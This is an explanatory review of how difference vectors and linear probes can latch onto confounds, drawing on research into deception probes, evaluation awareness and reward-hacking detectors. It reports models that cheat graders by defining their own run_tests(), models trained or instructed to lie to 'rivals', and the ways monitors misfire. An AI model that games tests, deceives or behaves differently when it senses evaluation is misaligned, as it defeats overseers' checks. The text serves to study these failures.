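Most of these concepts, such as an academic tone, run through a whole passage. For seven others, Agarwal made the negative passages by removing or replacing markers, such as "may" and "perhaps" for hedging, which is closer to a localized edit. Five of the seven scored near or below chance under every method, with averages of 0.41 for hedging and 0.39 for causation. Agarwal concludes that the models represent these concepts poorly at the chosen layer. But if the information were missing, the score would be 0.5, not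 0.39. Scores could fall below chance if a probe was trained on one passage of a pair and then tested on its nearly identical partner, which has the opposite label.

A vector fitted at one token position may not work at another. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) fitted directions at the last token, applied them to every token and kept the highest score. In every comparison, this gave a lower AUROC than reading only the last token.

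### Edits that change the length

The example gives the two answers equal lengths, but adding the `run_tests()` line would make the cheating answer longer. If an edit inserts eight tokens into the middle of a 392-token honest answer, every later token moves eight positions to the right.

Most current models encode a token's position by rotating the vectors that attention compares, with the angle proportional to the position. He et al. explain that the strength of a match between two tokens then depends on the distance between them. After the insertion, two later tokens are as far apart as before, but each is eight places further from every token before the edit. Their activations can therefore change even if the inserted text is an empty comment. Some other models add a vector for each position at the start, so the insertion changes even the starting vectors of later tokens.

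The averages also have different denominators. Let m be the mean activation of the honest answer and e the mean over the inserted tokens. If the other tokens don't change at all, the cheating answer's mean is (392m + 8e)/400, and the difference is

(392m + 8e)/400 − m = 0.02 · (e − m)

This effectively compares the inserted line with the average token of the honest answer. For the `run_tests()` line, the vector would partly encode how a function definition differs from ordinary code.

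Identical tokens also no longer cancel exactly, because the two means divide by different numbers of tokens. If the opening token had an activation of norm 1,000 in both answers, it would contribute 2.50 to one mean and 2.55 to the other. The leftover 0.05 is a fifth of what the later tokens contributed in the example above. Agarwal keeps the passages in a pair within 25 tokens of each other so that length can't serve as a cue, but 25 tokens is still 8 percent of a 300-token passage.

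When responses vary in length, the order of averaging matters. *Disentangling Steering Vectors* (Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues, 2026) takes one mean over all tokens from all responses, which gives long responses more weight. One could instead average within each response first, then across responses. Suppose inserting the same eight tokens turns honest responses of 40 and 392 tokens into cheating responses of 48 and 400. The inserted tokens make up 17 percent of the first cheating response and 2 percent of the second, so their weight is 9.3 percent when averaging within responses first, but 3.6 percent (16/448) when averaging over all tokens together.

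### Where information gathers after an edit

In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark used activation patching to trace the effect of a localized edit. They asked Llama 2 13B whether the statement "The city of Chicago is in Canada" was true. They then replaced "Chicago" with "Toronto", saved the activations, and copied them one at a time into the run with "Chicago". For each copy, they measured how far the model's answer moved toward "true".

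Activations in three places had a strong effect. The first group, on the city's name, probably encoded the city. The second was on the last word of the statement and the full stop after it. The third was at the end of the prompt, where the activations already decoded to words like "true".

Marks and Tegmark built their truth vectors from activations at the full stop, which comes after the whole statement but before the model's answer. When they used the last word instead, statements sometimes grouped by that word, so those ending in "China" clustered together whether true or false.

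Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, found that sentiment information similarly accumulates at punctuation. They gave Pythia 2.8B short stories in which one character loves parties and another hates them, and asked how one of them felt about an invitation. Patching only the commas after the phrases describing these feelings weakened the model's preference for the right answer by 37 percent, about as much as patching the phrases but not the commas (38 percent). They held the attention patterns fixed so that patching couldn't change which tokens the model attended to.

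The effect of the full stops relative to the phrases grew as more irrelevant text followed the phrases, from 0.29 times as much with no irrelevant text to 1.15 times as much with 22 irrelevant tokens. In real film reviews that the model had classified correctly, removing the sentiment direction from every token reduced accuracy to 62 percent, while removing it only at commas reduced accuracy to about 82 percent.

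Later work suggests that whether information gathers at punctuation depends on the model. In *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models*, Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned three models on logic questions, then set activations to zero either at the full stops and question marks or everywhere else. These marks were both necessary and sufficient for good performance in five of 12 layers in GPT-2, one of 24 in DeepSeek and none in Gemma. Setting activations to zero is a crude test, since it puts the model in a state it never normally reaches. But *The Geometry of Truth* also found an exception in Llama 2 70B, where information gathered at the full stop for statements about cities but not for those about Spanish translations.

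In *LLM-Microscope*, Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025) found that deleting commas, articles and other minor tokens lowered benchmark scores, even when they deleted only irrelevant ones. This supports the view that such tokens store context, but it doesn't show which token stores information about a particular edit.

The last token can lose that trace if the text continues long enough. Ichmoukhamedov and Martens (2025), in *Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats*, trained probes at the last token of short conversations that ended in a true or false statement. The probes worked well on other short conversations but poorly when more conversation followed the statement. Adding a fixed closing request to look for lies greatly improved the results. A request to count letters also helped, though less, so part of the benefit came from giving every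 conversation the same ending.

The choice of layer also matters, because attention moves information between tokens layer by layer. Marks and Tegmark found that true and false statements separate in the early-middle layers, and later for statements joined by "and" or "or". Tigges and colleagues found that sentiment directions from layers near the middle of the model transferred best to new text. In *Rhetorical Questions in LLM Representations* (2026), averaging over all tokens gave a signal in earlier layers than reading the last token did, but the last token was generally better in deeper layers, with an AUROC of about 0.8. Comparing read positions at a single layer can therefore favour one position only because of the layer chosen.

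### Before or after the behaviour

Ye, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *Where Steering Signals Come From*, tested how the choice of text and read position affects steering. They steered instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 9B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B toward 20 targets, such as mentioning dogs, sounding angry or refusing to answer. For each target they built vectors from 16 texts. Some contained only a prompt asking for the behaviour, some the prompt and a matching answer, and some only the answer. They took activations from the last token of each text or averaged them over all its tokens, then kept the best result over a range of layers and strengths. A steered answer counted as a success if another model judged it readable and on target.

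| Text | All methods and models, last token | All methods and models, mean | Difference vectors in Gemma, last token | Difference vectors in Gemma, mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 0.476 | 0.333 | 0.767 | 0.643 |
| Prompt and answer | 0.248 | 0.426 | 0.637 | 0.786 |
| Answer only | 0.216 | 0.198 | 0.496 | 0.324 |

Activations from the answer alone gave the weakest vectors, even though the answer contains the behaviour. Ye and colleagues conclude that activations are best read just before the model produces the behaviour, a point they call the execution boundary. The overall averages support this, but the results for difference vectors in Gemma are less clear, because averaging over the prompt and answer worked slightly better than reading the last token of the prompt.

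Comparing prompts with answers also changes more than the read position, because only the prompts contain an explicit instruction. A further test kept the text fixed. When each text had an instruction, three examples and an unfinished answer, the last token scored higher than the mean in all three models: 62.5 to 55.1 percent in Gemma, 64.0 to 52.7 in Qwen and 38.9 to 29.8 in Llama. With the examples but no instruction, the mean scored higher, by margins ranging from slight to clear.

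Some of the advantage may come from the word the model is about to write. The unfinished answers for "dog" stop at phrases like "with my", just before the model would write "dog", and a vector scores well on the test if it makes the model write about dogs. Ye and colleagues also tried tasks such as giving a word's opposite, where the next word changes from prompt to prompt and should mostly average out. Vectors from before the answer still steered far better than vectors from texts that included it. However, the texts with answers lacked the instructions and examples, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the read position either.

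The study's best difference vectors came from taking the activations for a prompt with an instruction, examples, a question and an unfinished answer, and subtracting those for the same question and unfinished answer alone. In Gemma, these vectors had a success rate of 0.863, compared with 0.601 for vectors from an ordinary contrast with neutral texts. The two texts end identically, so the subtraction cancels the effect of the local wording but keeps that of the instruction and examples.

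The `run_tests()` pairs can't provide a vector from just before the cheat, because the two answers are still identical there. To get a difference, a researcher would have to make the pairs differ earlier, such as by adding an instruction to cheat to one side, and the words of that instruction would then be a confound.

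## Probe tests in which the concept and the edit disagree

A confound that matches the intended concept on every contrast pair may not match it in other texts. Researchers can therefore fit a detector on pairs where the concept and the edit coincide, then score texts where they don't. For the `run_tests()` vector, the test texts could be honest answers that define a function called `run_tests()` and cheating answers that hard-code a result without mentioning tests. The cheating answers should score higher if the vector encodes cheating, but the honest answers should score higher if it encodes the words of the added line, and the AUROC for cheating would then fall below 0.5.

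### Control tasks

An early form of this worry concerned probes for grammar. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) explains that a probe may label "walk" as a verb because the model encodes the word's role in the sentence, or because the probe has memorised that "walk" goes with "verb". John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed a check in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). Researchers give every word in the vocabulary a random label, relabel the corpus with these labels, and train the same kind of probe on it. The random labels have no grammatical content, so any accuracy on this control task should come from memorising words. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. For parts of speech, Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes were more selective than multilayer ones at similar accuracy.

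Two papers have criticised the measure. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that a control task must treat "love" as always a noun or always a verb, so the task rewards pure memorisation and doesn't resemble language. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a method that looked highly selective by other measures but scored 74 percent on the control task, only 20 points below its score on the real one. The paper questions the assumption that activations contain nothing about a random label, since each label belongs to a word and activations encode words.

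Difference vectors are only averages, so memorisation is a small concern. The larger risk is that the activations contain the confound and that it matches the label, so a useful control has to target that confound. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) includes such a control for probes that predict whether copying a hidden state from a model's written reasoning into another run will succeed. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. The control shuffles the real labels among states at the same position, which keeps the success rate at each position but breaks any other link between state and label. The real probes' AUROC was higher than the controls' by an average of 0.284 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B, so the real probes had picked up more than position.

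The same control would be useless on the `run_tests()` pairs. All the answers that contain the added line are cheats and all the others are honest, so shuffling labels within either group changes nothing. The selectivity would be zero even if the vector encoded cheating perfectly. A control can separate a concept from a confound only if the two differ in some of the examples.

### Contrast-consistent search and its distractors

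Contrast-consistent search (CCS), which Collin Burns and others introduced to find what a model knows without using labels, also relies on contrast pairs, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". The method first subtracts the mean "Yes" activation from the activation of every "Yes" text, and the mean "No" activation from that of every "No" text. This removes the average difference between "Yes" and "No" activations, which is the vector the standard recipe would keep. CCS can discard this vector without losing the distinction between true and false answers because "Yes" is right for some questions and wrong for others, so truth does not coincide with the edit.

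CCS then trains a probe p, whose output is a probability, to make the following loss small for each pair:

[p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}²

The first term is smallest when the two probabilities add up to one, as they should for a statement and its denial. The second penalizes a probe that outputs 0.5 for every statement. Burns and others argued that few features besides knowledge would satisfy both conditions.

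Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that any yes-or-no property of the questions, such as whether a question mentions an animal, can make both terms of the CCS loss zero. Let h be 1 for questions that have the property and 0 for the rest, and set p(x⁺) = h and p(x⁻) = 1 − h. The first term is then [h − (1 − (1 − h))]² = 0. The second term is also 0 because one of the two probabilities is always 0. The proof does not show that a linear probe can express every such property, or that training would find it, so they also ran experiments.

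Researchers asked Chinchilla 70B about the sentiment of film reviews, adding "Banana" to a random half of the prompts and "Shed" to the other half. Three unsupervised methods, CCS, principal component analysis and clustering, classified sentiment well without the added words but dropped to 50 percent accuracy with them, no better than random guessing. Principal component analysis and clustering now sorted the reviews by the added word instead. CCS did the same from many of its random starting points, sometimes with 100 percent accuracy.

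A second experiment replaced the nonsense words with a character's opinion, again chosen at random: "Alice thinks it is positive" or "negative". The probes predicted Alice's opinion rather than the review's sentiment. They may have found a representation of Alice's beliefs, but Farquhar and colleagues warn in a footnote that the probes may only detect whether the word after "Alice thinks it is" matches the word in the final answer.

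In a third experiment, the prompt's worked examples showed that Alice gives wrong answers about companies because she dislikes capitalism, but the prompt never stated her opinion about the text in question. Almost half of the CCS probes followed Alice on texts about companies, while the other two methods mostly gave the right topic. This result is harder to explain by a surface match between two words.

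Logistic regression with correct labels worked well in all these experiments. The distractors were random with respect to the labels, so training on the labels could separate them from the concept, which it can't do for the `run_tests()` pairs.

The choice of pairs seems to matter more to CCS than its loss function does. Farquhar and colleagues cite Scott Emmons's observation that a principal component analysis of the pair differences, which ignores the consistency condition, is 97 to 98 percent as effective. Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, found something similar when they removed one term of the loss at a time. On film reviews, accuracy fell from 87 to 81 percent without the consistency term, but to 60 percent without the other term, which they say pulls the probe towards directions along which the activations vary most. Across nine datasets,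 CCS accuracy at the answer token ranged from 54 to 100 percent, and they traced its unreliable results to pairs that do not isolate a single contrasting feature.

A confound's prominence in the activations therefore matters, as well as its presence. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues took answers to mathematics problems, added features unrelated to correctness, and ran unsupervised methods on Llama 3.1 8B. Accuracy dropped sharply when the added feature was agreement with the user, but barely when it was the tense of a sentence. A long token part t would be a prominent confound.

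### Perfect aliasing in a game of allies and rivals

The CCS studies concern methods that don't use labels. In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (2026) introduced the term "perfect aliasing" and showed that this aliasing causes the same problem for labelled probes.

The experiment is a game in which a system prompt gives the model a secret bit, for example that an access flag is set to 1. A user who claims to be either an ally or a rival then asks for the value. To play well, the model must tell an ally the truth and a rival the opposite. Matched trials differ in a single word, "ally" or "rival".

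If the model answered with the digit itself, the output word would be another confound, since an honest answer to an ally is always the same digit as the secret bit. Jayabahu therefore used a randomized codebook. Each trial draws two letters and assigns them to the two values at random, so that the model might have to reply K for 1 and L for 0, and the reverse on another trial. The letter then has almost no correlation with the value. Every trial gets four labels:

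| Label | Meaning | Example with an ally | Same example with a rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | The secret bit | 1 | 1 |
| Prescribed answer | The value the game calls for | 1 | 0 |
| Letter | Whether the prescribed letter is the alphabetically first (0) or second (1) of the two | 0 (K) | 1 (L) |
| Actual answer | The model's reply, converted back to a bit | Depends on the model | Depends on the model |

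The probe is a logistic regression on the activation at the last token before the answer. Suppose a researcher fits it only on ally trials, which resembles building a lie detector from a model's honest behaviour. The prescribed answer matches the truth in every example, so a probe for truth and a probe for the prescribed answer have the same inputs, labels and weights.

On rival trials, the label for truth and the label for the prescribed answer are opposites. Ten rival trials in which the bit is 1 and ten in which it is 0 give 100 comparisons. If the probe ranks the trial with bit 1 higher in 20 of them, its AUROC for truth is 0.2. For the prescribed answer, the positive and negative examples are swapped, so the same scores rank the other 80 comparisons correctly and the AUROC is 0.8. Because the labels are opposites, the two AUROCs always add up to one, whatever the model has learned. A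 truth probe that scores far below chance on rival trials is therefore a very good probe for the prescribed answer on those trials.

Jayabahu trained Gemma 2 9B by reinforcement learning until it lied to every rival. At the final layer, the probe fitted on ally trials had an average AUROC for truth of 0.006 on rival trials, over three training runs. A probe fitted on ally and rival trials together, with the secret bit as the label, scored 1.000 on the same activations, so the low score does not show that the model had learned to hide the truth or had stopped representing it.

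| Model | Lies to rivals | Fitted on allies | Fitted on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, trained | 100% | 0.006 | 1.000 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained | 100% | 0.056 | 1.000 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B, trained | 99.6% | 0.023 | 1.000 |
| Gemma 2 9B, instructed to lie | 79.7% | 0.015 | 1.000 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained, constant answer | 46.5% | 0.815 | 1.000 |
| Mistral 7B, trained, constant answer | 53.5% | 0.969 | 1.000 |

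The two models with constant answers gave every rival the same value, which was false about half the time, yet their ally-fitted probes still tracked the truth fairly well. Perfect aliasing therefore doesn't force a probe to follow the wrong label. Which label it follows depends on the model, the layer and the details of the fit. In one Gemma run, the probe tracked the truth at layer 16 but fell to 0.354 at layer 26 and 0.008 at layer 27.

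The mixed probe is also not just the ally-fitted probe with its sign reversed. In four of the trained models, the two probes' directions at the final layer had cosines between 0.53 and 0.59, whereas a reversed probe would have a cosine of −1. The mixed probe can't work by combining the prescribed answer with whether the user is a rival either, because the secret bit equals the prescribed answer for allies and its opposite for rivals, and no weighted sum of those two features can reproduce that pattern.

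Mixed fitting used 700 examples and ally fitting about 350, and only mixed fitting included rivals, so the experiment does not show how much of the improvement came from separating the labels. It does show that the secret bit was still linearly recoverable. Mixed fitting needs labelled examples of lying, which developers would not have for a model that has never been caught lying.

Another limitation is that the system prompt states the secret bit, so the mixed probe may read a copy of that input, which would be weak evidence of what the model believes. Jayabahu tested this with a version of the game in which the model had to infer the bit, for instance by comparing the lengths of two queues. In Gemma 2 9B, a stated bit was readable by layer 4. A probe for the inferred bit stayed at chance through layer 16 and then rose to 1.000, so it can't have been reading a copied word. But the models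 did not lie reliably in this version, and three attempts to train one to do so failed. The clean result of 0.006 against 1.000 therefore comes from the simpler game, in which the answer is a single letter.

### Refitting can change the answer

Fitting a new probe for each condition adds another source of confusion. Jayabahu wrote 15 versions of the instruction to lie to rivals and gave them to the same Llama 3.1 8B, in the game without a codebook. Jayabahu took a probe from one version and froze it, then compared it on each of the other 14 with a new probe fitted on that version's own ally trials.

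On rival trials, the frozen probe's AUROC stayed between 0.875 and 1.000, while the refitted probes' AUROCs ranged from 0.080 to 1.000. The refitted scores alone make it look as though some instructions inverted the model's representation of truth. Under one instruction, both probes classified held-out ally trials perfectly, but on the same rival trials the refitted probe scored 0.080 and the frozen one 0.986. The model lied almost equally often under two of the instructions, in 80.3 and 80.5 percent of rival trials, yet the refitted probes scored 0.998 and 0.080.

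Perfect accuracy on held-out data of the same kind could not show which probe would track the truth, because the aliasing is just as complete there. Testing the `run_tests()` vector on new exercises with the same added line has the same problem. Freezing the probe isn't always better, however, because it tests only whether one particular direction still works, while refitting tests whether any direction does. Probes fitted on the stated bit fell as low as 0.282 when Jayabahu moved them to the inferred bit, while refitted ones reached 1.000.

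### Do instruction pairs capture an intention to deceive?

Many deception probes are trained on pairs that differ only in a short instruction. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) follow each of two system prompts with the same statement, such as one about the blue whale, as if the model had written it. The default prompts tell the model to pretend to be either "an honest person" or "a deceptive person" making statements about the world. The probe learns to tell the two prompts apart using activations averaged over the statement. The researchers leave out the statement's last five tokens so that the probe can't use whether it turns out to be true.

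They trained 2,000 such probes on Gemma 2 9B, varying the prompt pair, the set of facts, the layer and the tokens, and measured how well each probe detected deception in other data. The choice of prompt pair explained 70.6 percent of the variance in performance, compared with 2.7 percent for the layer, 2.5 percent for the facts and 0.6 percent for the tokens. In Llama 3.3 70B, the prompt pair explained 71.0 percent.

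Natarajan and colleagues take this as a sign that the probes capture the intention to deceive. They argue that different prompts ask for different kinds of deception, whereas different facts only change the content. But a new prompt pair has new words as well as a new kind of deception, so one would also expect the 70.6 percent from a probe that tracks wording. The small effect of the facts doesn't favour either reading, because the same statement appears on both sides of each pair and most of its contribution cancels, whether the remainder represents an intention or a few words.

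Their tests on other data are better evidence. They wrote prompt pairs for 16 kinds of deception, including bluffing, evasion and forgery, and generated a test set for each kind with differently worded prompts. In eight of the 16 test sets, the probe built for that kind of deception ranked in the top three, compared with about three sets expected by chance. The matched probe also beat the default one in 12 sets. Probes that responded only to the exact words of their training prompts would not have produced these results. The bluffing probe, for example, could still have responded to a request for a bluff, which its test set contains in other words.

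They also found that scores from six of the probes, including those for evasion, exaggeration and white lies, had correlations between 0.84 and 0.97, and suggest that these probes share a direction for deceptive intent. That may be so, but the prompts share other features too. In 13 of the 16 pairs, the deceptive prompt has more words than the honest one, and five of the six correlated probes come from such pairs. A second set of 34 prompt pairs, which rephrases the general contrast between honesty and dishonesty without naming a type of deception, would make a fairer test. Probes from all 34 should perform about equally well if they capture intention, but their performance should vary widely if they capture wording.

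The probe's failures are harder to explain if it detects an intention to deceive. The default probe scored an AUROC of 0.374 on questions from MASK, a benchmark that pressures models to lie about facts they know. It often flagged harmless fiction. In one example, a system prompt cast the model as a Boeing spokesperson who should play down certain information. The model answered a question about the 737 MAX truthfully, but the probe flagged the answer as deceptive, so its score matched the instruction rather than the model's behaviour.

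Jayabahu derived how closely these two labels agree. Let d_honest be how often a model lies under the honest instruction, and d_deceptive how often it lies under the deceptive one. If the two instructions are equally common, and the test includes only cases where the deceptive instruction calls for a lie, the labels "told to deceive" and "lied" agree at the rate

γ = ½ · [(1 − d_honest) + d_deceptive]

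If a model always follows the instruction, γ = 1 and the label for the instruction always matches the label for whether the model lied, so the two can't be told apart. Llama 3.1 8B lied in 11.8 percent of cases under the honest instruction and 68.8 percent under the deceptive one, which gives γ = 0.785. The labels therefore differ in about a fifth of the cases, which can be used to distinguish them.

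The formula gives a different result for the pairs that Natarajan and colleagues used. Both sides contain the same statement, so if it is false on one side it is false on the other, which makes the two rates equal and γ exactly 0.5. The label is therefore independent of whether the statement is false, as intended. But if "intends to deceive" means that the prompt asked for deception, the two labels are the same by definition, and no result on these pairs can separate them.

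Jayabahu tested probes fitted to instruction pairs in the ally and rival game, using five wordings of the honest and deceptive instructions. A probe fitted on four wordings detected the deceptive instruction in the fifth with an AUROC between 0.404 and 1.000, depending on the wording and the layer. A probe that had learned an intention common to all five wordings should transfer more evenly, although some of the range comes from the choice of layer. Jayabahu also tested whether the probe could distinguish obedience from disobedience when the model had been told to deceive. Only two of the five wordings had enough cases of both. The scores were 0.607 and 0.080, so the probe did not consistently indicate whether the model actually lied.

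The results are consistent with a probe that detects an instruction to deceive and depends partly on the instruction's wording. Such a probe can be useful when the instruction and the lie occur together, but it would be much less useful against a model that decides to deceive without being instructed to.

### Evaluation or the look of an evaluation?

Researchers have run similar tests on probes for evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell whether it is being tested. Test questions tend to have numbered options and terse wording, while ordinary requests are looser. In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) varied context and format separately. She began with the usual contrast between benchmark questions and ordinary chat prompts. She then added the opening lines of dialogues from a test dataset, and chat prompts that another model had rewritten as benchmark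 questions. She matched the lengths of the two main groups and probed the last token in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct.

The table shows the share of prompts that each probe classified as evaluation at layer 24. The standard probe was trained only on benchmark questions and chat prompts, while the paired probe was trained on all four groups.

| Prompts | Standard probe | Paired probe |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | 98.8% | 98.5% |
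| Opening lines of test dialogues | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Chat prompts | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Chat prompts in benchmark format | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The standard probe evidently relied on format. It still classified almost all the chat prompts as ordinary use after they were rewritten in a formal academic tone without the benchmark layout, so formality was not the cue. Some rewritten prompts accidentally contained answers. Removing these raised the share classified as evaluation from 55–70 percent to about 94 percent, since a test question with its answer filled in looks less like a test.

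The paired probe's success is less conclusive. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) describes the probe as recovering a genuine signal of context. But Devbunova tested it on a held-out fifth of the same four groups, so it could have scored well by learning to recognise each source. The opening line of a dialogue may contain no sign that it comes from a test, which makes a score of 100 percent suspicious. The probe also classified none of 920 prompts from two safety benchmarks as evaluation, though it should have flagged some if it had learned a general concept of being tested. Devbunova calls the dialogue lines a proxy and does not claim that models lack evaluation awareness.

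A later forum experiment on the same 8B model used something closer to a localized edit. Each question appeared in both formats, and the evaluation and deployment versions within a pair differed only in a short marker phrase. At layer 24, the difference vector had an AUROC of about 0.99 on new questions with familiar phrases. With new phrases it fell to 0.635, no better than random directions, prompt length and format, which reached about 0.64. At layer 12, the AUROC with new phrases was still 0.898. The layer 24 vector probably encoded the marker phrases themselves, while the layer 12 vector captured something more general. Selecting the layer with the best score on familiar phrases would therefore have led to the wrong choice. This is one experiment on one model, and other models may not show the same pattern across layers.

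For some models, the distinction between format and concept may be blurred. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* asked models whether prompts came from tests and sorted the reasons they gave. In models with fewer than five billion parameters, over 90 percent of the reasons were formatting and artificial-looking details. Near 12 billion parameters, the share was about 60 percent, and more reasons concerned the prompt's purpose or memory of a particular benchmark. A model's stated reasons may not reflect how it reached its answer. But if a small model recognises tests almost entirely by their format, a probe that tracks format may describe that model accurately and still fail to detect what the researcher means by evaluation.

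### Comparing probes with the text alone

A text-only baseline is a classifier that uses the text but not the model's activations. The simplest kind, a bag of words, counts words and ignores their order. On the `run_tests()` pairs, a search for the function's name would reach an AUROC of 1.0, so a perfect score from a probe adds no evidence that the model represents cheating. Comparing the probe with the baseline is informative on examples where the words suggest the wrong label.

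Choo, Song and colleagues (2026) made such a comparison in *Structured but Silent* for a more ordinary concept, what a user's request requires. Their probes predict whether a request needs outside information, whether it needs calculation or other processing, and whether it asks for a change to an external system, such as a booking. They fitted the probes on 1,600 requests, using the last token before the model's reply, and then wrote 220 requests with misleading words. One says that a report titled "Current Stock" lists 44 cables and asks how many it lists. The title suggests that the model must look up live data, but the answer is already in the request.

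The table shows how often each method got all three properties right. Guessing would be right about one time in eight.

| Method | Ordinary requests | Misleading requests |
|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | 83.3% | 38.6% |
| Word and character sequences | 86.0% | 35.9% |
| Sentence embeddings | 84.1% | 37.3% |
| Probes on four models | 92.5–94.8% | 58.2–62.3% |

The probes lead the best text-only method by about 7 to 9 points on ordinary requests and by about 20 to 24 on misleading ones. This is good evidence that activations can contain information about a request beyond its vocabulary, and that a linear probe can extract it. The comparison with sentence embeddings matters because they come from another trained language model rather than word counts.

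The probes still lost more than 30 points on the misleading requests, so they too had relied partly on surface cues. In Llama 3.1 8B, their accuracy was 73 percent on requests designed to mislead about outside information and 67 percent on those designed to mislead about processing. They did best on changes to external systems, with 97 percent against 79 for the bag of words. But the definition of that property also depends most directly on wording, because Choo and colleagues based it on the explicit verbs in the request. "Find a hotel", for example, never counts as a booking, even if the user plans to make one.

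## The case of cheating in code

Programming exercises make it easier to check what a "cheating" vector detects, because researchers can run an answer to see whether it solves the problem or only satisfies the grader. This lets them label answers without relying on the model's activations. But the labels have confounds, and a vector or probe can score well by detecting a confound instead of cheating.

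### A placebo vector that stopped the cheating

The "hacking vector" built from 20 pairs of cheating and clean solutions comes from a 2026 forum experiment on Qwen3-4B, a small open model. Its author wanted to use the vector for gradient routing, a training method that confines what a model learns from unwanted behaviour to a separate set of weights. Developers then delete those weights before release. To use this method, researchers normally label the training examples that show the behaviour, and the author hoped that a difference vector could replace the labels.

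The model trained on programming exercises by reinforcement learning, which makes answers that earn a high reward more likely. It could define its own `run_tests()` to earn the reward without solving the exercise. In the original version of this environment, the untrained model tries to cheat in only 0.09 percent of its answers. To save time, the author added four ready-made cheating answers to each batch for the first 30 steps, alongside about 28 answers the model wrote.

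Routing with the hacking vector seemed to work perfectly. The author then tried a placebo vector, built the same way but from pairs unrelated to the intended concept, in this case pairs about vampires and werewolves.

| Direction used for routing | Share of held-out answers that cheat |
|---|---|
| Cheating versus clean solutions | 0.000 |
| Vampires versus werewolves | 0.000 |
| Random direction | 0.094 |
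| No routing | 0.323 |

The author traced this result to the added answers, which all cheated and all came from outside the model. The model's own early answers almost never cheated, so at the start of training, cheating was almost perfectly correlated with coming from another source.

Text from another source can differ from a model's own text in many ways, since a model mostly writes words it gives a high probability. Let δ be the difference between the average activations for the answers added from another source and for the model's own answers. A vector v separates the two averages by v · δ, which is zero only if v is perpendicular to δ. If δ is large compared with the spread of the activations along v, even an unrelated vector can separate the two sets of answers. Adding clean solutions from the same outside source would have weakened the link between source and cheating.

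The random direction's result is harder to interpret. Each evaluation used 32 exercises, so 0.094 corresponds to about three cheating answers. The random direction also lay outside the part of the activation space that the trainable weights could affect, while the other two lay inside it. This difference, rather than the random direction's lack of meaning, may explain its worse result. With only one placebo, we also can't tell how often an unrelated vector would do as well.

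### Sorting the model's own answers

The author then ran the training without the added answers and saved the first version of the model that produced both correct solutions and cheats. The model now wrote every answer itself, so a direction could no longer succeed by detecting an answer's source.

The author scored each direction with an F-beta score, which combines two measures. Precision is the share of flagged answers that really cheat, and recall is the share of cheating answers that the detector flags. With precision P and recall R,

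F_β = (1 + β²) · P · R / (β² · P + R)

The author set β to 0.5, which gives precision more weight than recall. A detector with a precision of 0.8 and a recall of 0.4 scores 0.67, while one with a precision of 0.4 and a recall of 0.8 scores 0.44. The author assumed that false alarms would do more harm than missed cheats, because gradient routing still works when 40 to 50 percent of the labels are missing. Nobody had tested this assumption.

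| Where the author measured | True labels | Model-written pairs | Hand-written pairs | Placebo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residual stream | 0.69 | 0.33 | 0.37 | 0.26 |
| Weight gradients | 0.57 | 0.44 | 0.19 | 0.37 |
| Inside the trainable weights | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.27 | 0.20 |
| Output of the trainable weights | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.28 | 0.20 |

The score for guessing depends here on the share of answers that are cheats, whereas for AUROC it is always 0.5. A detector that flags every answer has a recall of 1 and a precision equal to that share. If 22 percent of the answers were cheats, this detector would score 0.26, the same as the placebo in the residual stream.

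The direction fitted on true labels reached 0.69 in the residual stream, so a single direction could separate these answers fairly well there. The hand-written pairs mostly missed this direction, scoring 0.11 above the placebo in the residual stream but 0.18 below it in the weight gradients, which are the changes that training would make to the weights. The model-written pairs scored above the placebo in all four places and may have captured something about cheating. Some of these differences are probably noise, since a direction fitted on true labels should not score below one fitted on either kind of pair, as it did in the last two rows.

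The experiment is only indirect evidence about localized edits. Each pair consisted of a cheating and a clean solution to the same exercise, and the two solutions could differ by one added function or by much more. In the model-written pairs, the solutions were separate answers, so they could differ throughout. The author also divided the average differences by their variability, so the resulting vectors are not quite the plain difference vectors of the recipe.

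The study is small, with one checkpoint of one model and one placebo. It tested pairs about code, philosophy and other subjects, and reports the coding pairs because they did best. Choosing the best performers would tend to raise the reported scores, which makes the negative result more convincing. But the study can't rule out that another set of pairs would work.

### When the label records which model wrote the answer

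A classifier's label can also be the source of the text. In *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026) trained two versions each of Qwen 2.5 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Falcon3 7B, one on examples of reward hacking and the other on ordinary instructions. Both versions answered the same prompts, and the researchers trained a linear classifier to identify which version had produced the activations. Its inputs were features from a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents an activation as a long list of features, most of them zero.

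Under this labelling, an honest answer from the hacking version counts as hacking. The two versions may also differ in tone, length and format because they were trained on different datasets. Their weights differ too, so their activations could differ even if they wrote the same answer. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) nevertheless describes the classifier as predicting "the probability of reward hacking".

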